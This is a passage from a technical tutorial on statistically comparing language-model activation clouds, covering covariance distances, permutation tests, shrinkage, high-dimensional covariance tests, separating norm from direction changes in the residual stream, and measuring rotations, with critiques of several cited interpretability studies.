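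One remedy is to remove tokens with extreme norms. In Qwen3 8B, dropping all activations with norms more than five times the median removed only 0.8% of tokens, but it reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7. The result depends on the cutoff. At layer 30, a cutoff of twenty times the median removed almost nothing and left the share at 75%, while a cutoff of five times the median reduced it to 8%. An analyst should look at the distribution of norms before choosing a cutoff, apply the same cutoff to both conditions, and report how many tokens each condition lost.

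The other remedy is to project the dominant direction out of every activation. As with erasure, both conditions need the same projection, or the edit itself may create a difference. Either way, the removed part deserves a separate comparison, because the model may depend on it. When Delisle and Tan replaced the coefficient of the first component in Qwen2.5 7B with its average, the model's loss on ordinary text rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

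Choosing a suitable layer can also limit the influence of extreme tokens. In Pythia 160M, the first component accounted for 5% of the variance at the embedding, 93% at layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation. Dividing every activation by its norm before the comparison would also limit their influence, but the comparison could then no longer detect changes in length.

### Three distances between covariance matrices

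The simplest measure is the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the average norm of the two matrices makes it independent of the units:

$$\tilde F = \frac{\lVert\Sigma_A-\Sigma_B\rVert_F}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert\Sigma_A\rVert_F+\lVert\Sigma_B\rVert_F\big)}.$$

It is 0 for identical matrices and √2 (about 1.41) for matrices of equal norm whose clouds vary in entirely separate directions.

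The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats both clouds as normal distributions. It is the average, over activations from B, of the logarithm of how much more probable they are under B than under A. For normal distributions it splits into two terms:

$$D(B\,\Vert\,A) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma_A^{-1}\delta \;+\; \tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_A^{-1}\Sigma_B) - d - \log\frac{\det\Sigma_B}{\det\Sigma_A}\Big].$$

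The first term is zero if the means agree, and the second is zero if the covariance matrices agree.

The Fréchet distance also has a part for each:

$$W^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Big(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2\big(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The square root of the second part is the Bures–Wasserstein distance between the covariance matrices. Cabassi, Pigoli and colleagues (2017), in *Permutation tests for the equality of covariance operators of functional data*, define it more intuitively, as the Procrustes distance. The two covariance matrices can be written as L_A L_Aᵀ and L_B L_Bᵀ, where L_A and L_B are each determined only up to an orthogonal map. The distance is the smallest Frobenius norm of L_A − L_B R over all orthogonal maps R. If the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, its square is the sum of the squared differences between the standard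 deviations along them.

The table applies the three measures to the changes of the square.

| Change | F̃ | KL, mean term | KL, covariance term | Fréchet², mean part | Fréchet², covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Variance from 1 to 4 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation from 0 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Scaling by 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
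| Rotation about the mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The KL divergence depends on the order of the conditions. For the change of correlation, it is 0.51 nats from B to A, as in the table, but 1.27 nats from A to B. Some papers report the average or the sum of both directions, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is for one direction, the average or the sum.

The measures also weight directions differently. F̃ compares variances, so the directions of greatest variance dominate it. The KL divergence compares ratios of variances, so doubling the variance counts equally in every direction. Suppose one of 50 directions has 99.9% of the variance and the other 49 share the rest equally. If the variance doubles in all 49 small directions, F̃ is only 0.00014, while the covariance term of the KL divergence is 7.5 nats. If instead the variance of the large direction rises by 10%,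 F̃ is 0.095 and the KL divergence is 0.002 nats. The Fréchet distance compares standard deviations, so its weighting falls between those of the other two. The choice between these measures matters less once massive activations are handled properly.

### How large a difference chance produces

The KL divergence's sensitivity to low-variance directions is also a weakness, because sample covariance matrices are least reliable there. The next table shows the values to expect when both conditions are sampled from the same 50-dimensional normal distribution, with variance 1 in every direction, so that the true value of both distances is zero.

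| Activations per condition | F̃ | KL, covariance term | Range of sample eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 27 nats | 0.09 to 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.3 nats | 0.60 to 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 nats | 0.86 to 1.15 |

With 100 activations per condition, F̃ is larger than for the change of correlation in the square, although here nothing has changed. The reason is the number of entries. A covariance matrix in 50 dimensions has 1,275 distinct entries, each with a small error, and the Frobenius norm adds up their squares. For n activations per condition the expected value is approximately

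$$\tilde F \approx \sqrt{\frac{2(d+1)}{n+d+1}}.$$

At d = 4,096, even 10,000 activations per condition give 0.76, so a projection onto a few dozen principal components is needed here too.

The eigenvalues spread out because PCA picks the directions in which the sample happens to vary most. For a large sample of n points from a d-dimensional distribution with variance 1 in every direction, they fill the range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². The smallest eigenvalues distort the KL divergence most, because it divides by them. If n ≤ d, some are exactly zero and the divergence is infinite or undefined.

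Real clouds are rarely round. The formula for F̃ still holds approximately if d is replaced by the effective dimension (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²), which is d for a round cloud and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. With an effective dimension of 8 and 100 activations per condition, chance alone gives an F̃ of about 0.41. Since the effective dimension differs between models, layers and datasets, no single threshold for F̃ works for all of them. By contrast, the expected KL divergence between two samples from the same normal distribution doesn't depend on the distribution's shape.

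### Centre, shuffle and recompute

A permutation test finds the level of chance from the data themselves. If the condition makes no difference to the spread, shuffling the labels A and B should not matter either. Cabassi and colleagues give a version for covariances that works with any distance. For two conditions the steps are:

1. Subtract from each activation the mean of its own condition.
2. Compute the distance between the two covariance matrices.
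3. Pool the centred activations, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the observed one.

If k of N shuffles give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). Cabassi and colleagues use k/N, which can be exactly zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explains that adding 1 is better because the observed arrangement is also one that chance could have produced. With 1 added, the smallest possible p-value from 10,000 shuffles is about 0.0001.

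The test does not require a formula for the sampling error. *A robust covariance testing approach for high-throughput data* (2016) points out that the observed and shuffled values have the same bias, so the bias needs no correction. *Transportation-Based Functional ANOVA and PCA for Covariance Operators* (2022) also uses shuffling to calibrate a statistic based on optimal transport, the theory behind the Fréchet distance. It uses shuffling rather than resampling with replacement because shuffling gives nearly exact error rates.

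The first step is easy to forget, but without it each shuffled group mixes two clouds with different centres, and the gap between the centres counts as variance. Both shuffled groups contain about the same amount of this extra variance, so it adds much more to the denominator of F̃ than to the numerator. For example, two round clouds might each have 100 activations in 50 dimensions and the same covariance matrix, but centres so far apart that squared distances between the clouds are 1.4 times those within them. The observed F̃ is still about 0.82, but the shuffled values fall to about 0.59, so the test will almost always report a change of covariance that does not exist.

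Any other step that uses the labels has to be repeated in every shuffle. PCA is a common example when its components are chosen on A alone. Those components fit chance variation in that sample, so A will appear to vary more along them than B. Choosing the components on the pooled, centred activations avoids this bias.

With paired data, shuffling should keep the pairs together. For the activations aᵢ and bᵢ of item i, define

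$$D_i = (b_i-\mu_B)(b_i-\mu_B)^\top - (a_i-\mu_A)(a_i-\mu_A)^\top .$$

The average of these matrices equals Σ_B − Σ_A. Exchanging the two activations of an item reverses the sign of Dᵢ, so each shuffle gives every Dᵢ a random sign and recomputes the norm of the average. Tokens from the same prompt all get the same sign or, in unpaired data, move to the same group. The right way to shuffle depends on which observations are dependent. For example, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two kinds of attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Heads in the same layer receive the same input, so the paper shuffled labels only within layers.

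The test's null hypothesis is that the centred clouds have the same distribution, which is stricter than having equal covariance matrices. Clouds with equal covariance matrices could still differ in, say, how often extreme values occur. Equal sample sizes also help here, because the shuffled differences then vary about as much as the true sampling error, even if the two clouds have different shapes.

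### Shrinkage

Shrinkage reduces the noise in the estimates. It mixes the sample covariance matrix S with a round one:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,m I, \qquad m = \frac{\operatorname{tr} S}{d}.$$

Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 version computes α from the data. With α = 0.5, the eigenvalues in the example go from a range of 0.09 to 2.9 to a range of 0.54 to 1.96. All are well above zero, so the KL divergence is finite and much more stable.

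The permutation test is still needed after shrinkage, because the estimates for the two conditions can still differ by chance. Shrinkage should use the same α for both conditions, because different values could create a difference between the estimates.

Massive activations have to be handled first because they inflate the average variance m. If one of 50 directions has a variance of 999 and the other 49 share a total of 1, m is 20, about a thousand times the variance in a typical direction. Even α = 0.01 then adds 0.2 to every direction. This is ten times the variance most of them had, so it hides any change in those directions.

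### Published tests for many dimensions

Statisticians have developed tests that need no shuffling, mostly for genetic data with thousands of measurements on a few dozen patients. Li and Chen (2012), in *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices*, estimate the squared Frobenius norm of Σ_A − Σ_B without the bias that sampling error causes. The bias comes from multiplying each activation by itself. Their estimate leaves these products out. For centred activations its main terms are

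$$T = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}(a_i^\top a_j)^2}{n_A(n_A-1)}}_{T_A} + \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}(b_i^\top b_j)^2}{n_B(n_B-1)}}_{T_B} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j}(a_i^\top b_j)^2}{n_A n_B}.$$

If the covariance matrices are equal, T is close to zero on average, and its standard deviation is approximately 2T_A/n_B + 2T_B/n_A. A change is significant at the 5% level if T exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. In the example with 50 dimensions and 100 activations per condition, the standard deviation is 2, so the test has about an even chance of detecting a true squared difference of 3.3, or a true F̃ of roughly 0.26. The test can therefore detect changes much smaller than the raw sample value of 0.82.

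The normal approximation behind the 1.645 fails when one eigenvalue dominates. Li and Chen require tr(Σ⁴) to be negligible compared with (tr Σ²)², but the two are practically equal if 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. Zhang, Wang and Zhu observe in *Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2022) that existing tests reject too often or too rarely when their assumptions do not hold, and they approximate the distribution of their own statistic by a weighted sum of chi-square variables. An analyst who doubts the assumptions can also compute T and calibrate it by shuffling.

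A test based on the sum of all squared differences can miss a change in a few entries. Cai, Liu and Xia (2013), in *Two-Sample Covariance Matrix Testing and Support Recovery*, therefore look for the largest single difference relative to its standard error:

$$M = \max_{j\le k}\;\frac{(\hat\sigma_{jk,A}-\hat\sigma_{jk,B})^2}{\hat\theta_{jk,A}/n_A+\hat\theta_{jk,B}/n_B}.$$

Here σ̂ is an entry of the sample covariance matrix and θ̂ is the estimated variance of the product that σ̂ averages. Because M is the largest of many values, its threshold grows with the number of coordinates. At the 5% level it is

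$$4\log d - \log\log d - \log(8\pi) - 2\log\log\tfrac{1}{0.95}.$$

For d = 50 the threshold is 17, so some entry has to differ by about 4.1 standard errors. For d = 4,096 it has to differ by 5.8.

Two changes to the round cloud with 50 dimensions show when each test works, again with 100 activations per condition. In the first, the correlation between two coordinates rises from 0 to 0.8. The squared Frobenius difference is 1.28, less than one standard deviation of T, so Li and Chen's test will usually miss the change. Cai and colleagues' test can detect it because the changed covariance entry differs by about 4.9 standard errors. In the second, the variance along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1) rises from 1 to 4. Every covariance entry changes by only 0.06, less than half a standard error, so the largest difference looks like chance. Li and Chen's test can detect this change because the squared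 Frobenius difference is 9, or 4.5 standard deviations of T.

The second case is probably more typical of the residual stream, where a change in one direction usually affects many coordinates at once. Li and Chen's statistic stays the same if both clouds are rotated together. Cai and colleagues' largest-entry test depends on the choice of coordinates, so it is more useful when single coordinates mean something, as SAE features often do. It can also show which entries changed, although finding the directions that changed generally requires other methods. For differences that are both rare and faint, *Multi-level Thresholding Test for High Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2019) offers a compromise by applying several thresholds to the entries.

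### Academic texts and hate speech in two models

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) used a covariance test to check whether related concepts in language models differ in spread when their means are close. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the older BERT-large. They compared sentences about computer science with lines from Shakespeare, sentences about information security with sentences about the theory of computation, and hateful tweets with other tweets. All the tweets came from one collection on the 2020 US presidential election, so platform and period could not explain a difference between them. Each class had 100 sentences.

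For each sentence, they averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens. The cosine ratio in the table is the distance between sentences of different classes divided by the distance within a class, so 1 means no separation. For the covariance matrices, they reduced the activations to 50 principal components, computed F̃, and compared it with the values from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels.

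| Pair | Model | Cosine ratio | F̃ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.406 | 1.238 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT-large | 1.487 | 1.267 | < 0.001 |
| Information security, theory of computation | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.358 | 1.268 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT-large | 1.505 | 1.195 | < 0.001 |
| Hate speech, other tweets | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.025 |
| | BERT-large | 1.012 | 0.492 | 0.130 |

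Both academic pairs differ in mean and in covariance. The means of hateful and other tweets almost coincide, and the evidence that their covariances differ is weak in GPT-OSS-20B and absent in BERT. This is consistent with a separate comparison of each coordinate's distribution, in which hateful and other tweets were the most similar pair among the six classes.

Ponde and colleagues also put a classification instruction before each sentence, such as a request to label the text as hate speech or not, and excluded the instruction's tokens from the average. This did not reveal a significant difference for hate speech, where F̃ fell to 0.389 in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.058) and to 0.483 in BERT (p = 0.165). For computer science and Shakespeare in GPT-OSS-20B, F̃ fell from 1.238 to 1.157 but remained significant (p < 0.001). They suggest that the shared instruction pulls all sentences towards a common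 region, but they did not test this separately.

As described, their permutation test shuffles the labels without first centring each class. For the academic pairs, whose means clearly differ, this makes the shuffled values too small and the p-values unreliable. The conclusion probably still holds, because the observed F̃ values lie between 1.195 and 1.268, while the average expected by chance is at most about 0.82 for normally distributed data with 50 dimensions and 100 sentences per class. A few extreme sentences could raise the chance level, so the test is worth repeating with centred data. For hate speech, the means are so close that centring should hardly matter.

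The cause of the academic result is also unclear. The Shakespeare class consists of famous quotations and the computer science class of short definitions, so they differ in style and perhaps length as well as topic. Length matters because an average over more tokens generally varies less. A longer sentence also dilutes any massive activation at the first token, which has a weight of one tenth in an average over ten tokens and one twentieth in an average over twenty.

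The result for hate speech in GPT-OSS-20B is weaker than its p-value suggests. That p-value is the smallest of four for this pair, which was tested in both models with and without the instruction. Multiplying it by four to correct for the number of tests gives 0.10. Ponde and colleagues call the result marginal and conclude that neither the mean nor the covariance carries a reliable signal.

They also split the Gaussian KL divergence into its mean and covariance terms. For computer science and Shakespeare, the covariance term made up 43% of the total in GPT-OSS-20B and 40% in BERT. For the two computing topics, it made up 44% and 47%, respectively. For hate speech, it made up 93–94% in both models. They interpret the small rise from the first pair to the second as a sign that the shape of the cloud matters more as the means converge. By their own measure, however, the means did not converge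 in BERT, where the cosine ratio rose from 1.487 to 1.505. The high share for hate speech is what one would expect if the two distributions were identical. Two samples of 100 from the same normal distribution in 50 dimensions give a covariance term of about 27 nats and a mean term of about 1, a share of 96%.

The study does not rule out a modest difference either. With 100 sentences per class, Li and Chen's test would have about a 50% chance of detecting a true F̃ of 0.26. With 1,000 per class, it would have about the same chance of detecting a true F̃ of about 0.08. It would also be worth testing the tweets at a fixed token instead of averaging over the sentence, and at other layers, since the final layer of a language model mainly serves to predict the next token.

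## Separating a change of norm from a change of direction

A covariance test can be significant even if no activation has changed direction, because changing the activations' lengths also changes their covariance matrix. The distinction between length and direction matters because the next normalisation layer divides out length and keeps direction.

### Length, mean and spread

The rule that links the average squared norm to the mean and the variances follows from writing each activation as μ + (x − μ) and expanding its squared norm:

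$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + 2\mu^\top(x-\mu) + \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term averages to zero, because deviations from the mean sum to zero. The last term averages to the sum of the variances of all coordinates, so

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma .$$

When activations have thousands of coordinates, the variances can easily make up most of the expected squared norm. Suppose the mean has length 10 and each of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 0.05. The variances add up to 205, while the squared length of the mean is 100, so the typical norm is 17.5. If every variance rises by 20%, the typical norm rises to 18.6 although the mean has not moved. The typical angle between an activation and the mean also grows from 55 to 57 degrees, so a larger norm does not prove that the activations were scaled up without changing direction.

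It is just as easy to mistake a change of norm for a change of direction. Take a cloud with mean (10, 0) and variance 1 in both coordinates, and multiply every activation by 1.1. The mean moves to (11, 0), so δ is (1, 0). An SAE feature along the first axis would match δ perfectly, and if the cloud is normally distributed, a linear probe can tell the conditions apart with 68% accuracy, even though no activation has changed direction. In general, scaling by a factor s gives δ = (s − 1)μ_A, so a high cosine similarity between δ and the baseline mean μ_A suggests scaling. It doesn't prove it, because a real translation can also point along the mean.

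Uneven scaling leaves no trace in δ at all. Suppose each activation gets its own factor, and the factors average 1, have variance v and are unrelated to the activations. The mean then stays put, while the covariance matrix becomes

$$\Sigma_B = (1+v)\,\Sigma_A + v\,\mu_A\mu_A^\top .$$

If the factors in the example vary by 10% (v = 0.01), the variance rises from 1 to 2.01 along the first axis but only to 1.01 along the second. An analyst might then look for a feature that fires more variably, even though only the vectors' lengths have become less uniform.

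### Norms, unit vectors and three probes

The first step is to compare the distribution of norms in the two conditions at the same token position. The smallest detectable change depends heavily on the model. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* measured norms three quarters of the way through seven models, on ten kinds of text. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the average norm in the Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma 2 9B. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the standard error of a difference in average norm is about 0.4% of the norm for a typical Llama model and 2.4% for Gemma, so a 1% change would be detectable in Llama but not in Gemma.

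Pooling all prompt tokens makes the comparison much worse. The variation in norm rises to 140% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 479% in Qwen2.5 7B, mainly because the first token has massive activations. The variation also depends on the kind of text. In Gemma, it ranged at the last token from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. With paired data, the logarithm of ‖bᵢ‖/‖aᵢ‖ is more sensitive. Its average measures uniform scaling and its spread measures uneven scaling.

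The second step is to divide every activation by its norm and repeat the comparisons of mean and covariance. (For a model with LayerNorm, first subtract the average coordinate from each activation.) Any difference due purely to scaling, even or uneven, disappears. But a difference that remains may take another form. Unit vectors all have squared length 1, so the identity becomes

$$1 = \lVert\mu_u\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_u ,$$

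where u marks quantities computed on unit vectors. If their spread grows, their mean has to get shorter. Raising the second variance of the original square from 1 to 4 left its mean at (3, 0), but the mean of the unit vectors goes from (0.93, 0) to (0.80, 0). A mean difference between unit vectors can thus come entirely from a change of spread in the stream, which is a good reason to report both versions.

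The third step is to train three probes to predict the condition: one on raw activations, one on unit vectors and one on the norm alone. If the raw and unit probes do equally well, direction is sufficient. The norm may still carry some of the same information, which the norm-only probe tests. A linear probe on the norm can use only an overall rise or fall in length, so it should also get the squared norm as an input if the spread of lengths may have changed.

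The angle-norm study trained these probes on four datasets, one covering the truthfulness of answers, two the sentiment of film reviews and one the toxicity of comments. The table shows accuracies averaged over the seven models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Raw activation | Unit vector | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
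| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

The raw and unit probes differed by at most 0.9 points in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm-only probes averaged 50% even in Gemma, where norms vary most, so norms can vary without being informative. The norm may carry a slight signal for truthfulness, where the norm-only probe scored above 50% in all seven models.

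The norm does carry some information about other properties. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, trained the same three probes to recognise parts of speech in Pythia 410M. The probes scored 82.3% on the full vector, 81.6% on the unit vector and 29.7% on the norm, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

### Steering with separate controls for angle and norm

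Probes measure what information an activation contains, and later layers may not use it. To test what the norm does, the angle-norm study steered the models with separate controls for the two quantities. Let s be the unit vector along the mean difference for a concept, r the norm of an activation x, and v the unit vector along the part of x perpendicular to s. Steering replaces x with

$$y = \beta\, r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; v\right).$$

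γ is the cosine similarity between the new activation and the concept direction, and β multiplies the norm. For example, if s = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), then r = 5 and v = (0, 1). With γ = 0.8, the result is (4, 3) for β = 1 and (4.8, 3.6) for β = 1.2. Additive steering, the usual method, adds a multiple of s and reaches the same direction at (5.33, 4), where the norm is 6.67. It therefore changes angle and norm together, and its single strength setting does not show how much each changes.

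The next table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) as a multiple of its value without steering. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in the behaviour that steering was meant to produce.

| γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Behaviour, β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
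| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer lowers perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and has little effect on the behaviour. This is clear evidence that the norm has an effect of its own, but the effect is large only where steering has already badly damaged the model. Perplexity at γ = 0.7 is 83.5 times its normal value, or 4.4 extra nats of loss per token, and the behaviour improves less than at γ = 0.3, where the norm changes perplexity by about 1%.

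The norm had less influence in another of the study's comparisons, in which the same multiple of s was added to every activation. Restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference to behaviour or perplexity. All these results come from steering at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

### How length acts despite normalisation

If every layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, a change of length can act only through the additions that later layers make. Multiply the stream h by β and follow it through the next block:

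$$\beta h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(\beta h)) = \beta\Big[h + \tfrac1\beta\,F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\Big].$$

The same step works at every later block, and the final normalisation removes the common factor β. Making the stream 20% longer is therefore equivalent to shrinking everything that later layers add by 17%. So a change of norm near the end of the network generally has less effect than the same change near the start, because few additions remain.

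The equivalence suggests a simpler explanation of the steering result than the one in the angle-norm study. Extreme steering may give later layers an unfamiliar input, to which they respond badly, and a longer stream may dilute their response. The study did not test this. It suggests instead that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the steered concept, but β enlarges the concept and everything else in the same proportion, and the next block receives the same input for every β.

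Later additions also turn the stream less, because the stream grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that it grows because, if L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared norm of the sum is L. At that norm, a further perpendicular addition of length 1 turns the stream by 27 degrees when L is 4 and by 7 degrees when L is 64. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions relative to the stream drop sharply near the middle of the network and recover only in the last few layers.

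Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that layernorm removes the residual stream's norm from each layer's input, so a layer can adjust its output to that norm only on average across tokens. In their alternative architecture, how far a layer rotates the stream does not depend on the stream's norm. This architecture outperformed ordinary transformers, most clearly in very deep models. It also removes the component of each layer's output parallel to the stream, so the improvement may not come from the treatment of norms alone.

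Vardhan and Teja compared changes of norm and direction in Pythia 410M. At each of eight middle layers, they moved every activation by the same distance, changing either only its length or only its direction. For example, moving an activation of norm 20 by a distance of 5 either scales it by 0.75 or 1.25, or turns it by 14 degrees. At this distance, turning raised the model's loss by 3.76 nats, and scaling raised it by 0.70. But scaling did more harm on 200 sentence pairs testing subject-verb agreement, where it reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while turning reduced it to 87.9%.

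The norm can therefore matter a lot for grammar even though a probe can recover little grammatical information from it. Vardhan and Teja suggest that it encodes a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree, but the correlation between norm and depth is only 0.14, which accounts for 2% of the variance. Their comparison of losses is also uneven, because the distances were equal when applied, but by the last of the eight layers the turned activations had drifted 35.9 from their original values and the scaled ones only 12.7.

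The loss result does not hold for every architecture. It recurred in OPT 1.3B, which uses LayerNorm like Pythia, but in TinyLlama 1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, scaling did about five times as much damage as turning at small distances. This conflicts with the view that the forward computation depends mainly on direction. One RMSNorm model is not enough to show that the type of normalisation causes the difference, and the probe results give no reason to expect such a reversal, since most of the models in the angle-norm study also use RMSNorm. An analyst who needs to know whether length matters should test it in the model being studied.

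### Signs, coordinate magnitudes and confidence

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) report a result that seems to give magnitude a larger role. They took the final activation in four language models, replaced each coordinate with +1 or −1 according to its sign, and computed the next-token scores from the result. The token that the full activation predicted was among the top five for 56% to 94% of prompts, depending on the model. When they randomly permuted the signs across coordinates, that token was never among the top five. They conclude that signs encode content and magnitudes encode confidence.

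"Magnitude" here means the absolute size of a single coordinate, not the norm. The activations (4, 1) and (1, 4) have the same norm and the same signs but point 62 degrees apart, so coordinate magnitudes help to determine direction. The signs alone approximate the direction. If the coordinates are normally distributed around zero, the cosine similarity between an activation and its pattern of signs is about 0.80. The finding that signs preserve much of the content is therefore compatible with the finding that direction represents concepts, and neither is evidence that the norm helps to represent them.

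The claim about confidence has weaker support. Keeping the signs of only the 800 largest coordinates improved the predictions in three of the four models, from 56% to 76% in Qwen3-32B. This shows that magnitude identifies the coordinates that matter, but not that it measures confidence. In another experiment, Nalagatla and colleagues derived a usable measure of confidence from signs alone. They scored candidate answers by sign agreement and used the gap between the two highest scores. Across eight models, this gap distinguished correct from incorrect readings with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.98.

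There is better evidence for a link between confidence and the norm of the whole vector, through a specific mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last MLP that write in directions that hardly affect the scores of individual tokens. Their output makes the vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks its other components. Suppose there are two tokens, and the first token's score is the first coordinate of the normalised vector while the second token's score is the negative of that coordinate. A final residual stream of (3, 1) becomes (1.34, 0.45), which gives the first token a probability of 94%. If a neuron adds (0, 3), the stream is (3, 4) and becomes (0.85, 1.13), so the first token is still the more likely one but its probability falls to 85%.

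This is consistent with the rule that scaling the final stream has no effect, because the neuron adds a perpendicular component. That changes the stream's direction as well as its length, so the change is visible in unit vectors too. The mechanism needs the division by each token's own norm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by dividing by a constant instead. After fine-tuning, the loss of GPT-2 models of all sizes rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 nats per token on filtered web text. But GPT-2 Medium became overconfident, and the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Replacing the outputs of its three main confidence neurons with their averages had increased the original model's loss, but it had no effect on the modified model. Ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened these neurons,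 and Baroni and colleagues think other causes probably contributed to the overconfidence.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same confidence neurons, with very similar properties, so these neurons cannot explain why the two differ in confidence.

*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in four models answering TruthfulQA questions, a large norm does not by itself imply high entropy, but larger changes in the activation from one token to the next go with higher entropy. The fourth column of the table shows this change divided by the norm.

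| Model | Average norm | Change between tokens | Change divided by norm | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,420 | 1,601 | 0.25 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 567 | 303 | 0.53 | 0.374 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 137 | 68 | 0.49 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.570 |

The first claim is right, as Llama has by far the smallest norm and the second-highest entropy. The second does not hold after correcting for scale. The models rank in the same order by change as by norm, and Gemma's activation changes least relative to its norm, although its entropy is highest. In any case, comparing four models with such different scales could hardly settle the matter. A better test would compare tokens within one model at the same layer, and separately measure the part of the norm that lies in directions with little effect on the token scores.

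## Identifying a rotation

With length out of the way, what remains is a change of direction. Researchers call at least four different changes of direction a rotation.

| What turns | How to measure it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cloud (a common rotation) | Fit one orthogonal map that takes every activation in A, about the mean, to its counterpart in B | Paired data |
| The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix | Compare the directions of greatest spread in A and B | A sample from each condition |
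| A concept direction, such as the mean for true statements minus the mean for false ones | Compute it in two conditions, or at two layers, and take the cosine similarity | Labels for the concept |
| Single activations | Take the angle between each activation and its counterpart | Paired data |

The strongest claim is that all activations have undergone the same rotation, because this requires all distances and angles within the cloud to stay the same. Such a rotation usually also turns eigenvectors, concept directions and single activations, but each of these can turn without it.

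### Why the data must be paired

Principal angles are the usual measure of how far eigenvectors have turned. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) applied them to weight matrices, but they work equally well for covariance matrices. They are computed with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with non-negative entries called singular values. If the columns of E_A and E_B are the k leading eigenvectors of each condition, the singular values of E_AᵀE_B are the cosines of the k principal angles. k should be smaller than d, because for k = d both sets of eigenvectors span the whole space and every angle is zero.

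These angles can be large even when little has changed. If the variances along two axes change from 1.1 and 1 to 1 and 1.1, the leading eigenvector turns by 90 degrees, although neither variance has changed by more than 10%. When two eigenvalues are this close, sampling error alone can produce such a turn.

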